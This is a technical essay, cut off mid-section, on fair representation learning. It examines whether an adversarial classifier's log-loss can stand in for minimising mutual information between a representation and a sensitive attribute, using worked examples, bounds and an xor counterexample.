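# Whether adversarial training can stand in for minimising mutual information in fair representation learning

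## Fair representations and the two training objectives

In fair representation learning, one party converts records about people into a new form, called a representation, before anyone else makes predictions from them. The representation should keep whatever helps with the prediction and lose whatever shows that a person belongs to a protected group. X is the original record, Z is its representation, and the encoder is the function (now almost always a neural network) that turns X into Z. The sensitive attribute S is the group membership that Z should hide, such as gender, race or an age band. Y is the label of the main task, for instance whether a borrower repaid.

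In the usual setting, a data owner holds X and S, trains the encoder and publishes Z, and then can't control what an unknown number of strangers do with it. *Learning Fair Representations* (Zemel, Wu and colleagues, 2013) treats the owner as an impartial party concerned with fairness and the user of Z as a vendor who wants to classify people well. *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (Madras, Creager and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes indifferent vendors, who care only about accuracy and will discriminate if that improves it, from adversarial vendors, who set out to discriminate. Protecting Z against an adversarial vendor also protects it against an indifferent one, because a vendor trying to maximise accuracy will not produce a larger disparity than one trying to maximise disparity.

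In *10 Years of Fair Representations*, Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues (2024) regard this separation of roles as the one advantage that no competing approach shares. An organisation that controls both the data and the final classifier can use fairness methods that are easier to interpret and, on tabular data, perform at least competitively. The case for fair representations therefore depends on a guarantee that covers classifiers that do not yet exist when the owner publishes Z. Testing Z against one classifier, or even five, does not establish that guarantee.

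### Why deleting the column fails

Deleting S from the data and publishing the rest fails because other columns carry the same information. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) gives the example of a bank that trains a model on twenty years of loan data with no record of skin colour. If postcode correlates with racial origin, the model can still sort applicants by race without anyone intending it. The legal scholars Barocas and Selbst call such cases "redundant encodings".

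*Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) separates simple proxies, such as ZIP codes, surnames and occupations, which can each reveal a person's group alone, from complex ones, where several features point to the group only in combination. Browsing history is an example of a complex proxy, and *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) cites it as a combination of features that can reveal a person's gender. A data owner could find and delete the proxies as well, but a ZIP code or an occupation may also carry legitimate information about the risk of a loan, which deletion would remove too. An encoder can be more selective because it can blend and distort columns instead of dropping them whole, but this requires a measure of how much of S is left.

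### Measuring what Z reveals

Most of the definitions can be illustrated with a population of two equal-sized groups, S = 0 and S = 1, and a single bit Z. Z equals S for 80% of the people in each group and differs from S for the other 20%.

Entropy, H(S) = −Σ p(s) log p(s), measures the uncertainty about S before observing Z. It is in bits when the logarithm is base 2 and in nats when it is natural, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. Two groups of equal size have an entropy of 1 bit, while a 90/10 split has only 0.47 bits because guessing the majority group is usually right.

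Conditional entropy, H(S|Z), is the average uncertainty about S that remains after seeing Z. In the example it is 0.72 bits, the entropy of an 80/20 split.

Mutual information is the difference between the two, I(Z;S) = H(S) − H(S|Z), or 0.28 bits here. It is zero exactly when Z and S are independent. *InfoFair* (2021) points out its advantage over correlation, which measures only linear dependence. Suppose Z is 0 for everyone in one group and is +1 or −1, with equal chance, for everyone in the other. The correlation between Z and S is zero, but the mutual information is one bit because the absolute value of Z determines the group.

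The Kullback-Leibler divergence, D(P‖Q) = Σ P(z) log (P(z)/Q(z)), measures how far a distribution P is from a distribution Q. The bit is 1 with probability 0.8 in group 1 and 0.5 in the whole population, so the divergence of the first distribution from the second is 0.28 bits. This matches the mutual information because I(Z;S) is the average, over the groups, of the divergence of each group's distribution of Z from the whole population's.

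Log-loss scores a classifier that outputs probabilities. If the classifier gives the true group probability r(s|z), the loss is −log r(s|z). In the example, an 80% forecast has a loss of 0.32 bits when it is right and 2.32 bits when it is wrong, which averages to 0.72 bits. This average equals the conditional entropy, the lowest average log-loss that any classifier can reach. *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning* (2020) uses this fact to describe the worst-case attacker.

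The parity gap, which measures decisions instead of information, is the difference between two groups' rates of favourable decisions, |P(Ŷ=1|S=1) − P(Ŷ=1|S=0)|, where Ŷ is the decision. A lender who approves everyone whose bit is 1 approves 80% of one group and 20% of the other, a gap of 0.6. Most of this literature measures fairness by this gap, but a gap of zero does not make a procedure fair in every sense. Zemel and colleagues mention an employer who interviews both groups at the same rate but deliberately picks unqualified members of the protected group, expecting them to fail.

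### Two objectives

Zemel and colleagues started the field with a method that maps each person, with certain probabilities, to one of a fixed list of prototypes. They trained the mapping on the sum of the error in reconstructing X, the log-loss in predicting Y, and a fairness penalty. The fairness penalty adds up, over all prototypes, the absolute difference between the two groups' average probabilities of assignment. They argued that if this penalty is small, the mutual information between Z and S is small as well. The method uses neither an adversary nor an estimate of mutual information. Because the list of prototypes is finite, the group averages are easy to compute directly.

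Counting no longer works once Z is a vector of real numbers from a deep network, because hardly any two people share a value. *Censoring Representations with an Adversary* (Edwards and Storkey, 2015) replaces the count with a second network, the adversary, which learns to predict S from Z while the encoder learns to make it fail. The paper tests this method on two public datasets. Adult contains census records of 45,222 people, and the task is to predict an income above $50,000, with gender as the sensitive attribute. The other dataset contains about 100,000 American hospital records, and the task is to predict readmission, with race as the sensitive attribute. In most comparisons the method beat the prototypes by a statistically significant margin. However, the score was accuracy minus a multiple of the parity gap, so it measured the decisions of particular classifiers and not I(Z;S).

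Those two lines of thought lead to two training objectives. The first names the quantity that the owner wants to be small:

minimise over the encoder and the task classifier: L_task + β · I(Z;S)

L_task is the loss on the main task, usually the log-loss for Y, and β sets how heavily leakage is penalised. Some papers constrain leakage instead of penalising it. *Information-Theoretic Fairness with A Bounded Statistical Parity Constraint* (2025), for example, maximises the representation's information about the task while keeping its mutual information with S at or below a chosen ε.

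The second objective is a game:

minimise over the encoder and the task classifier, maximise over the adversary r: L_task − λ · E[−log r(S|Z)]

E stands for the average over people, so the last term is the adversary's log-loss. The adversary is trained to lower this loss and the encoder to raise it, with λ setting how much weight the loss has in the encoder's training. Madras and colleagues instead use the adversary's absolute error, averaged within each group separately so that a small group counts as much as a large one.

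The penalty in the first formula depends only on the joint distribution of Z and S, while the penalty in the second is the score of one network at one moment in its training. The formulas look alike, and authors have often switched between them with little comment. People train on the second because they cannot evaluate the first, which would require the exact distribution of Z within each group, and nobody can write that down for the output of a neural network on real data. Edwards and Storkey express the hope behind this substitution in their abstract, where they write that minimising the adversary's performance "ensures there is little or no information in the representation" about S. This is doubtful because the adversary's log-loss gives only a lower bound on I(Z;S).

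Both objectives remain in use. *FairEnc* (2026) minimises an estimate of mutual information in a model that detects glaucoma from eye images and text, and *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* (2026) uses adversarial training of a predictor against a discriminator as a standard baseline.

### One training step

The common method of adversarial training comes from domain adaptation. Ganin and Lempitsky (2014), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, wanted image classifiers that would work on real photographs after training on, say, synthetic ones. To find features that look the same in both domains, they attached a classifier that guesses the domain and trained the features to make it fail. If the classifier guesses the group instead, the result is an adversarial fair encoder. Edwards and Storkey credit this line of work as their inspiration.

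The device that makes it convenient is the gradient reversal layer, which sits between the encoder and the adversary and has no trainable weights of its own. On the forward pass it hands Z on unchanged. On the backward pass, when the training algorithm sends back the gradients that tell each weight which way to move, it multiplies whatever passes through by −λ. Ordinary gradient descent then does the rest:

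- encoder: θ_f ← θ_f − μ (∂L_task/∂θ_f − λ ∂L_adv/∂θ_f)
- task classifier: θ_y ← θ_y − μ ∂L_task/∂θ_y
- adversary: θ_d ← θ_d − μ ∂L_adv/∂θ_d

Each θ is a set of weights, μ is the learning rate and L_adv is the adversary's log-loss. A fuller account, *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015), also multiplies the adversary's step by λ, so a small λ slows the adversary's learning.

As an example of one training step, suppose Z is a single number z and the adversary has a single weight u, so that its probability for S = 1 is r = 1/(1 + e^(−uz)). If u is currently 0.5 and the encoder maps a person from group 1 to z = 2, the adversary gives group 1 a probability of 0.73, for a log-loss of 0.31 nats.

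The gradient of that loss with respect to u is (r − 1)·z, or −0.54. Descent with a learning rate of 0.1 therefore raises u from 0.5 to about 0.55, which makes the adversary's prediction slightly more confident for the same z. The gradient with respect to z is (r − 1)·u, or −0.13. Without the reversal layer, this gradient would make the encoder raise z, and this person would become easier to recognise. The reversal layer flips the sign (take λ = 1), so the encoder's weights shift to lower z towards 0, where the adversary's predicted probability is 0.5. The encoder also receives the task classifier's gradient, which may well push z the other way, and its update follows the sum of the two.

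By the same arithmetic, the encoder receives hardly any signal when the adversary is nearly certain, because r is close to 1 and the factor (r − 1) almost vanishes, although this is when Z leaks most. The signal also vanishes when the adversary has learned nothing and u is near zero. Edwards and Storkey describe this dilemma in general terms. They tried freezing the adversary whenever its accuracy rose above a threshold such as 90%, and freezing the encoder whenever that accuracy fell below, say, 60%, and found that this sometimes helped.

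They also acknowledge that the inner maximisation is never completed. Fully training the adversary before every encoder update would be unrealistic, so they alternate single steps. They support this heuristic with good results elsewhere but offer no guarantee that it converges. The fairness penalty also has a trivial solution, since an encoder that maps everyone to the same Z defeats every adversary. Only the task loss, or a requirement that X can be reconstructed from Z, prevents this.

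### Why anyone wants mutual information

The parity gap is a property of a single classifier, and the owner cannot inspect classifiers that others have not built yet. The owner therefore needs a property of Z alone that limits the parity gap of every classifier built on Z.

For some years the standard argument for mutual information was the data-processing inequality: nothing that a vendor computes from Z can contain more information about S than Z does, so I(Ŷ;S) ≤ I(Z;S). That is true, but it speaks of bits, and a regulator wants to know about approval rates. Gupta, Ferber and colleagues (2021), in *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation*, supplied the missing link. Let S have two values, let π be the share of people with S = 1, and let D be the parity gap of any decision rule that sees only Z. Their theorem says that

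I(Z;S) ≥ g(π, D)

where g is never negative and rises strictly with D. An owner who forces I(Z;S) down thereby forces down the largest parity gap that any user of Z can produce, whatever that user's classifier or intentions.

The proof uses the total variation distance between the two groups' distributions of Z, which is the largest difference in probability that the two assign to any one set of values. This distance is also the largest parity gap that a rule that uses only Z can produce. By the identity from the one-bit example, I(Z;S) is a weighted average of the Kullback-Leibler divergences between each group's distribution and the pooled one. By an inequality known since the 1970s, a Kullback-Leibler divergence cannot be small when the total variation distance is large. Together, these steps give a lower bound on I(Z;S) for every parity gap.

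With two groups of equal size the floor has an exact form. Sason (2015), in *Tight Bounds for Symmetric Divergence Measures and a New Inequality Relating f-Divergences*, gives the smallest possible sum of the two divergences at a fixed total variation distance, and for balanced groups I(Z;S) is half that sum. In bits, a parity gap of D requires

I(Z;S) ≥ 1 − h((1 + D)/2)

where h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p) is the binary entropy, the uncertainty of a coin that lands heads with probability p. A two-valued Z attains the floor, so nobody can improve on it. The one-bit example is such a case: its gap of 0.6 gives 1 − h(0.8), which is the 0.28 bits found earlier.

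| Parity gap D | Least I(Z;S) that permits it, in bits |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0018 |
| 0.1 | 0.007 |
| 0.2 | 0.029 |
| 0.3 | 0.066 |
| 0.5 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 1 |

To rule out a gap of 0.1 for every possible classifier, the owner has to show that Z carries less than about 0.007 bits about S, out of a possible one bit. For small gaps, a gap of D requires at least roughly 0.72·D² bits, so halving the tolerated gap cuts the permitted information to a quarter. An encoder that has removed 90% of the information about S, leaving 0.1 bits, may still permit a gap of 0.37.

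Mutual information does not determine the size of the gap. Consider two representations that each leak 0.01 bits. One reveals the group of 1% of people and nothing about the rest, so no classifier using it can have a gap above 0.01. The other gives a little information about everyone, as in the one-bit example but with the bit matching the group about 56% of the time, and it permits a gap of 0.12. If parity were the only concern, the total variation distance would be the more exact target. But mutual information also handles attributes with many values, and it splits into terms that a training procedure can bound, which is how Gupta and colleagues train their own encoder.

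Their published g is stricter than necessary. The proof bounds the parity gap by the integral of |p(z|S=1) − p(z|S=0)|, which is twice the total variation distance. For balanced groups, this makes the information budget about four times smaller than the exact formula does. In *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) calculated the information budget that g gives for Adult, where about 67% of people have S = 1. Guaranteeing that no gap exceeds 0.2 requires I(Z;S) below about 0.0044 nats, or 0.006 bits. They trained an encoder to that budget using a loose upper bound on the mutual information, which made the constraint stricter still. The gaps stayed close to zero, but the predictions were worse.

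They call the requirement exceedingly conservative, citing one of Gupta and colleagues' own plots, in which a representation with about 0.035 nats of mutual information shows a gap of only 0.15, while g would have allowed 0.0025 nats. They conclude that 0.035 nats is low enough to keep the gap within 0.15. This conclusion is too strong, because the plot shows only how one family of encoders behaved with the classifiers that people tried on it. A different Z with the same 0.035 nats could permit a gap above 0.25, and a guarantee for all users has to cover that Z too. Some of the conservatism comes from the published g, but the exact formula still limits the mutual information to hundredths or thousandths of a bit.

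Pushing the leakage that low also makes some error unavoidable, however the model is trained, when the groups differ in their base rates (the share of each group whose true label is positive). Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved that under exact parity the two groups' error rates must add up to at least the difference in base rates.

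## The adversary's loss as a lower bound on mutual information

To rule out a small parity gap for every possible classifier, an owner has to know the leakage, I(Z;S), to within hundredths or thousandths of a bit. Adversarial training instead gives the adversary's log-loss. Subtracting this loss from H(S) gives an estimate of the leakage that is never too high but can be too low by the full leakage or more. An exact identity gives the size of the error.

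### The identity

Let L(r) = E[−log r(S|Z)] be the adversary's average log-loss, and let p(s|z) be the true posterior, which is the share of group s among people whose representation is z.

1. By definition, I(Z;S) = H(S) − H(S|Z), and the conditional entropy is the average log-loss of the true posterior, H(S|Z) = E[−log p(S|Z)].
2. For every person, −log p(s|z) = −log r(s|z) − log (p(s|z)/r(s|z)), because the r terms on the right cancel.
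3. Averaging over everyone turns −log r(s|z) into L(r). For the remaining term, hold z fixed and average over s, which gives Σ p(s|z) log (p(s|z)/r(s|z)). This is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the true posterior from the adversary's forecast at that z.

Substituting into the definition gives

I(Z;S) = [H(S) − L(r)] + E[D(p(·|Z) ‖ r(·|Z))]

The expression in square brackets is the surrogate, the leakage that the adversary's log-loss implies. The last term is the gap. Gupta and colleagues use this identity for any predictor and any pair of variables, and *PASS* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) derives the gap for adversarial training.

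The gap is never negative. The natural logarithm satisfies log x ≤ x − 1 for any positive x, with equality only at x = 1. Hence −D(p‖r) = Σ p log (r/p) ≤ Σ p (r/p − 1) = Σ r − Σ p, which is at most zero because p and r each sum to one. The gap is zero only if the adversary's forecast matches the true posterior at every z that occurs.

In the one-bit example, Z matches S for 80% of each of two equal groups, so the leakage is 0.28 bits whatever the adversary does. The table shows how that amount divides for adversaries that predict a match with different confidence.

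| Forecast probability of a match | Log-loss (bits) | Surrogate (bits) | Gap (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.28 |
| 60% | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| 80% | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0.00 |
| 99% | 1.34 | −0.34 | 0.62 |

The adversaries in the last three rows all guess the group correctly for 80% of people, so their accuracy does not distinguish a gap of zero from a gap of 0.62 bits. The surrogate can also be negative, although mutual information never is.

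The inequality holds for averages over the whole population. On a finite training set, an adversary that has memorised individual records can have a log-loss below H(S|Z), and the surrogate then overstates the leakage. The owner should therefore measure the loss on records that were not used to train the adversary.

### Two ways to lower the surrogate

Rearranging the identity shows that the surrogate equals I(Z;S) minus the gap. If the surrogate falls by 0.1 bits during training, Z may have lost 0.1 bits of information about S, or it may have lost none while the gap grew by 0.1 bits. The training objective contains only the surrogate, so it improves by the same amount in both cases.

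Widening the gap can sometimes lower the surrogate more than removing information does. Suppose the adversary in the one-bit example has learned the correct 80% forecast, and the encoder changes the bit before the adversary's next update. If the encoder replaces the bit with a coin toss, which removes all the information, the adversary still forecasts 80%, so its log-loss rises to 1.32 bits and the surrogate falls to −0.32. If the encoder instead swaps 0 and 1, the adversary gives the correct answer a probability of only 20% for 80% of people. Its log-loss rises to 1.92 bits and the surrogate falls to −0.92, even though the leakage is still 0.28 bits, since anyone can swap the values back.

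The adversary soon learns the swap, so this gain is temporary. A lasting gap requires a pattern that the adversary cannot represent or that its training does not find. Gupta and colleagues note that the gap "can be arbitrarily bad" when the set of possible adversaries is restricted, as it must be in practice. They also criticise the usual shortcut of taking only one or a few gradient steps.

An owner can prove that a gap exists by freezing the encoder and training an attacker, a new classifier that predicts S from Z. If the attacker's log-loss is L(a), its own surrogate H(S) − L(a) is also a lower bound on I(Z;S). It follows that

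gap of the adversary ≥ L(r) − L(a)

An attacker that does no better than the adversary proves nothing, because it may have missed the same pattern.

Chen and colleagues attacked six adversarial methods using Motion Sense, a dataset of recordings from motion sensors. The encoders had to hide each person's gender and identity while keeping the activity recognisable. For each finished encoder, the attack trained a new classifier on the encoder's outputs and the true labels. The score was normalised accuracy gain, which rises with a classifier's accuracy. For gender, the adversaries trained with the encoders scored between 0.0% and 18.2%, and the new classifiers scored between 56.0% and 65.7%. With one method, Generative Adversarial Privacy, the adversary scored 0.0% on both attributes, while the new classifier reached 64.2% on gender and 49.5% on identity. These scores measure accuracy, so they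 do not give the gap in bits. But the adversaries failed largely because of their own weaknesses, since an ordinary classifier could still learn the information from the encoders' outputs.

### Why the same bound is safe for the main task

The identity holds for Y as well as for S. If the task classifier has an average log-loss L_task, then

I(Z;Y) ≥ H(Y) − L_task

If the task classifier predicts a balanced yes-or-no label Y from Z with a log-loss of 0.3 bits, Z carries at least 0.7 bits about Y. Z may carry more than this bound, which is no problem when Z is meant to be informative about Y. Training also tends to close the gap between the bound and the true value, because the encoder and the task classifier both lower their loss by making the information in Z easy to read.

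An adversarial fair encoder trains on two estimates of this form at once. Both err on the low side, which is dangerous for S because a low estimate puts no upper limit on the leakage, and the encoder lowers its loss by making the information hard for the adversary to extract. Gupta and colleagues therefore say that a method for minimising I(Z;S) should ideally use an upper bound.

Some papers derived the adversarial objective from mutual information and stated the direction of the bound. In *Invariant Representations from Adversarially Censored Autoencoders*, Wang, Koike-Akino and Erdogmus (2018) began with a penalty on I(Z;S), found it intractable, and substituted a lower bound, noting that equality holds when the adversary matches the true posterior. In the resulting game, the adversary maximises the bound and the encoder minimises it. They tested the method on images of handwritten digits,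 with the digit as S, so Z should keep the handwriting style but not the digit. They measured success by the loss and accuracy of an adversary trained alongside the encoder, so their evaluation can underestimate the remaining leakage for the same reason as their training objective.

*Learning Controllable Fair Representations* (2018) presents the adversarial term as a way to get a tighter upper bound on I(Z;S). This bound is I(Z;S) plus the divergence of the true group shares from an assumed set of shares. It is valid because a divergence cannot be negative, but computing it requires the true posterior. The paper replaces the posterior with an adversary, which gives a lower bound on the upper bound. The result can be above or below I(Z;S). The paper states that it equals the upper bound only if the adversary reaches its global optimum. If the assumed shares match the true ones, the upper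 bound equals I(Z;S) and the adversarial term is the ordinary surrogate, a lower bound on I(Z;S).

### A representation that reveals everything to a stronger classifier

The gap between the bound and the true mutual information can be as large as the entire entropy of S, even when the adversary is the best in its model class. For example, let S and A be independent variables that are each 0 or 1 with equal probability. The encoder outputs Z = (A, A xor S), where xor is 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they agree.

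| A | A xor S | S |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Each coordinate of Z is a fair coin flip that is independent of S. S is the xor of the two coordinates, meaning it is 1 exactly when they differ, so together they determine S and I(Z;S) is 1 bit. Gupta and colleagues mention xor as the classic example of synergy, where two variables predict a third only in combination.

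Suppose the adversary is a logistic regression. It computes a score t = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + b and gives group 1 the probability 1/(1 + e^(−t)). A good adversary would have high scores at (0,1) and (1,0), where S is 1, and low scores at (0,0) and (1,1), where S is 0. But for any choice of weights,

t(0,1) + t(1,0) = t(0,0) + t(1,1) = w₁ + w₂ + 2b

so raising the total score for group 1 raises the total for group 0 by the same amount. The loss is log(1 + e^(−t)) for someone in group 1 and log(1 + e^t) for someone in group 0. Both are values of the convex function log(1 + e^u), with u = −t in group 1 and u = t in group 0. The four values of u add up to zero, and the average of a convex function is at least its value at the average. The average loss is therefore at least log 2, or 1 bit, which is the loss of a coin toss. Setting all weights to zero achieves it. The best logistic regression forecasts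 50% for everyone, the surrogate is 0 bits and the gap is 1 bit.

A network with two hidden units recovers S. The first unit outputs z₁ + z₂, and the second outputs the larger of z₁ + z₂ − 1 and 0. The first output minus twice the second equals S, since it is 0 at (0,0) and (1,1) and 1 at (0,1) and (1,0). Subtracting one half and multiplying by 10 gives scores of +5 for group 1 and −5 for group 0. The log-loss is then about 0.01 bits, so this network's surrogate is 0.99 bits.

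When the encoder outputs Z = (A, S) and the adversary is the logistic regression, the surrogate can come as close to 1 bit as the adversary's weights allow. Replacing S with a new coin toss reduces both the surrogate and the leakage to zero. Replacing S with A xor S also reduces the surrogate to zero, but the leakage stays at 1 bit.

The adversarial term is the same for the last two encoders, so the task loss decides between them. If Y equals S for 80% of people and the task classifier has a hidden layer, the task loss can fall to 0.72 bits with the xor encoder but stays at 1 bit with the encoder that removed S. The complete objective therefore favours hiding S over removing it. This can happen whenever S helps to predict Y and the task classifier can detect a pattern that the adversary cannot. The coin A can be any feature of X that is unrelated to S and splits people evenly, as well as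 random noise from the encoder.

A lender with the small network could approve one group and reject the other, for a parity gap of 1. Even a lender restricted to linear rules could approve everyone with at least one 1 in Z, which accepts all of group 1 and half of group 0, for a parity gap of 0.5. V-information measures how much information a chosen family of predictors can extract under log-loss. It is zero here for logistic regression, even though a linear decision rule produces a large disparity.

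### What other adversarial losses measure

The identity applies to an adversary trained on log-loss. With a different loss, even an optimal adversary measures something other than I(Z;S).

Madras and colleagues chose their group-averaged absolute error to match the parity gap. In their method, LAFTR (Learned Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations), the adversary outputs a number h(z) between 0 and 1, and minimising that error amounts to maximising

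E[h(Z)|S=1] + E[1 − h(Z)|S=0] − 1

An optimal adversary sets h(z) to 1 wherever z is more common in group 1 than in group 0, and to 0 elsewhere. Its score is the total variation distance between the two groups' distributions of Z, and hence the largest possible parity gap. Madras and colleagues prove the part the owner needs, which is that no classifier's parity gap can exceed the optimal adversary's score. If a classifier has a parity gap of D, an adversary could copy or reverse its decisions and score exactly D, so the optimal adversary scores at least D.

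For equalised odds, which compares the groups' error rates instead of their approval rates, the adversary also receives Y, and its loss uses a separate average for each of the four combinations of group and label. An optimal adversary then measures the total variation distance between the groups among people with Y = 0, plus the same distance among people with Y = 1.

A weak adversary underestimates total variation just as it underestimates mutual information. In the xor example, the true distance is 1, but the best linear adversary trained on this loss reaches at most 0.5. That is still more informative than the estimate of zero from log-loss.

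The larger difference appears when one group is small. In the one-bit example, the mutual information falls from 0.28 to 0.10 bits if group 1 is 10% of the population, and to 0.012 bits if it is 1%. The total variation distance stays at 0.6 because it does not depend on the groups' sizes. *Trade-offs and Guarantees of Adversarial Representation Learning for Information Obfuscation* (2019) gives a reason to prefer bounds that do not depend on group proportions, which is that mutual information is close to zero when the groups are very unequal. Protecting a small minority therefore does little to improve the objective of an encoder trained against log-loss.

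Madras and colleagues tried both losses on Adult and found that theirs generally gave better accuracy at small parity gaps. The improvement was uneven elsewhere, which they attributed to unstable training. They also concede that their loss can be hard to optimise with gradients. If h comes from the usual logistic function, the gradient contains the factor h(1 − h), which is close to zero when the adversary is confidently wrong. The adversary then recovers slowly, whereas log-loss would give it a large gradient.

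Kairouz, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Fair Universal Representations using Adversarial Models*, study a whole family of losses. Their encoder must keep its output close to the original data, and their adversary minimises the alpha-loss

(α/(α − 1)) · (1 − r(s|z)^((α−1)/α))

This loss becomes log-loss as α approaches 1, and 1 − r(s|z), the probability of guessing wrongly, as α goes to infinity. For a fixed encoder, the optimal adversary raises each true posterior probability to the power α and rescales the results to add up to one. In the one-bit example with equal groups, it gives the more likely group a probability of 80% for α = 1, 94% for α = 2 and 100% as α goes to infinity.

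Against an optimal adversary, the encoder minimises Arimoto information of order α, a generalisation of mutual information:

(α/(α − 1)) · log [ Σ_z (Σ_s p(s,z)^α)^(1/α) / (Σ_s p(s)^α)^(1/α) ]

Arimoto's mutual information of order α tends to I(Z;S) as α approaches 1. As α approaches infinity, it tends to the logarithm of the ratio between the best chance of guessing S correctly with Z and the best chance without Z. The table compares the losses when Z is a single bit that matches S for 80% of each group.

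| Adversary's loss | What an optimal adversary measures | Equal groups | 90/10 split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-loss (α = 1) | Mutual information | 0.28 bits | 0.10 bits |
| Alpha-loss, α = 2 | Arimoto information of order 2 | 0.44 bits | 0.04 bits |
| Alpha-loss, α = ∞ | Improvement in the best guess | 0.68 bits | 0 bits |
| Group-normalised absolute error | Total variation distance | 0.6 | 0.6 |

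The zero in the third row contradicts a claim by Kairouz and colleagues. They say that Arimoto information reaches its minimum only when Z and S are independent, and conclude that the game promotes parity for every α. This is true for finite α but not for α = ∞. With a 90/10 split, a person whose bit is 1 belongs to the minority with probability 0.31, so the majority is still the better guess. Seeing Z never changes the adversary's guess, so its accuracy stays at 90% even though the parity gap can be 0.6. An owner who judges an encoder by whether the adversary beats the majority guess would miss this leakage.

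Their own experiments use log-loss. On synthetic data, the encoder added Gaussian noise to two groups with Gaussian distributions, and they tested the result with an attacker that knew the exact distributions. The attacker's accuracy was within about 0.7 percentage points of the theoretical optimum. This setting is favourable because the two groups have the same covariance, which makes the best attacker a logistic regression. Adding Gaussian noise also cannot produce anything like the xor pattern.

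Roy and Boddeti (2019), in *Mitigating Information Leakage in Image Representations*, change the encoder's goal and leave the adversary's loss alone. The adversary still minimises its log-loss, but the encoder no longer tries to maximise that loss. It tries to make the adversary's forecasts as uncertain as possible. With m groups, and U for the forecast that gives each group probability 1/m, the encoder minimises

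L_task + λ · E[D(r(·|Z) ‖ U)]

The divergence equals log m minus the entropy of the adversary's forecast. This maximum-entropy variant isn't a zero-sum game, because the encoder and the adversary optimise different quantities. The encoder's penalty doesn't involve the true value of S, so training can include records whose group is unknown.

They motivate it with two forecasts for a person in group 1 of three, (0.33, 0.17, 0.5) and (0.33, 0.33, 0.33). The log-loss is the same, but the first forecast is less uncertain. For a single person the difference is real. Averaged over everyone it disappears if the adversary is optimal, because the average log-loss of the true posterior is its average entropy. The penalty then becomes

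log m − H(S|Z) = I(Z;S) + log m − H(S)

The last two terms do not depend on the encoder, so with an optimal adversary the encoder again minimises mutual information. Roy and Boddeti also claim that, when S and Y are independent, the best encoder makes the optimal adversary's forecast uniform. That is possible only if the groups are equal in size, because true posteriors must average to the group shares. With a 90/10 split, the penalty cannot fall below 0.53 bits, even when Z is independent of S.

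The maximum-entropy variant behaves differently when the adversary is not optimal. Swapping 0 and 1 in the one-bit example no longer helps the encoder, because the adversary's forecasts are just as confident and the penalty stays at 0.28 bits. This may make training steadier. Roy and Boddeti studied a small game where the encoder, adversary and task classifier had one weight each. With the task classifier's weight fixed at zero, the standard game circled its stationary point without converging, while the maximum-entropy version converged. In a separate test on points from four Gaussian clusters, they froze the encoder and then trained a logistic-regression attacker to recover the sensitive attribute. Its accuracy was 63% with the maximum-entropy encoder and 70% with the standard one.

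However, the penalty is no longer a lower bound on the leakage. It is too high when the adversary is overconfident and too low when the adversary has failed to learn. In the xor example, the best logistic regression forecasts 50% for everyone, so the penalty is zero, its lowest possible value, even though Z determines S. Chen and colleagues' experiment on Motion Sense included BDQ, a method that also trains its encoder to make the adversary uncertain. BDQ's adversary scored 18.2% on gender, but the later attacker scored 56.0%.

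## Conditions under which the adversary measures the whole leakage

The surrogate equals I(Z;S) minus the gap, so lowering the surrogate lowers the leakage as long as the gap stays near zero while the encoder changes. The usual defence of adversarial training is that a good enough adversary keeps it there. That defence rests on four premises:

1. The adversary's family, meaning the set of forecasts it can represent, contains the true posterior p(s|z) for every encoder that training might reach.
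2. The adversary is optimal for the current encoder whenever the encoder updates.
3. The data are fresh and plentiful enough for the measured log-loss to match its population average.
4. The encoder's training settles at a minimum instead of cycling.

If all four conditions hold, the adversarial game and the penalty on I(Z;S) have the same solution. A deep network trained on real data satisfies none of them exactly, and each violation causes a different problem.

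### A family that contains the true posterior

In the xor example, the adversary was the best possible logistic regression and had unlimited data, yet it missed the entire bit of leakage, so more training could not have helped.

The obvious remedy is a larger adversary, but how large it has to be depends on the encoder. Sadeghi, Wang and Boddeti (2021), in *Adversarial Representation Learning With Closed-Form Solvers*, observe that the encoder is usually deep and the adversary shallow. If a deep encoder scrambles X without losing information, the adversary has to undo the scrambling before it can use whatever X reveals about S. Every encoder update also changes the posterior, so the adversary's family must contain each new posterior. However, a very large family can memorise its training records, which makes the data premise harder to satisfy.

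### An adversary that is optimal at every update

Let θ be the encoder's weights, φ the adversary's weights and J(θ, φ) the surrogate. For any fixed adversary,

I(θ) − J(θ, φ) = gap(θ, φ) ≥ 0

Suppose the adversary matches the true posterior at the current weights θ₀. The gap between I and J is then zero at θ₀, and it can't be negative anywhere else, so θ₀ is a minimum of the gap. A smooth function has zero gradient at a minimum, so I and J have the same gradient at θ₀. The encoder therefore moves in the right direction even though its gradient treats the adversary as fixed.

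If the adversary is not optimal, the gap between the mutual information I and the adversary's estimate of it generally has a nonzero gradient. The encoder follows the gradient of I minus the gradient of the gap, so part of each step may widen the gap instead of reducing I. An adversary that is optimal only within a restricted family gives the correct gradient for a smaller quantity, the information that this family can extract.

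In the one-bit example, an inaccurate adversary can give the encoder a gradient that is too small, zero or of the wrong sign. Let q be the probability that Z matches S, and r the adversary's forecast of that probability. The leakage changes with q at a rate of log₂(q/(1 − q)), which is 2 bits per unit at q = 0.8. The encoder instead receives a gradient of log₂(r/(1 − r)), which is 0.58 at r = 0.6 and zero at r = 0.5. At r = 0.3 it is −1.22, so the encoder raises q and leaks more.

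An adversary can easily end up on the wrong side of 50% by lagging behind. Suppose that the encoder controls q directly, there is no task loss, and both players start at 80%. The adversary's single weight u is the log-odds of its forecast. With losses in nats and a learning rate of 0.1, one simultaneous update is

q ← q − 0.1·u  and  u ← u + 0.1·(q − r)

The table compares this game with one where the adversary reaches its optimum before every encoder update.

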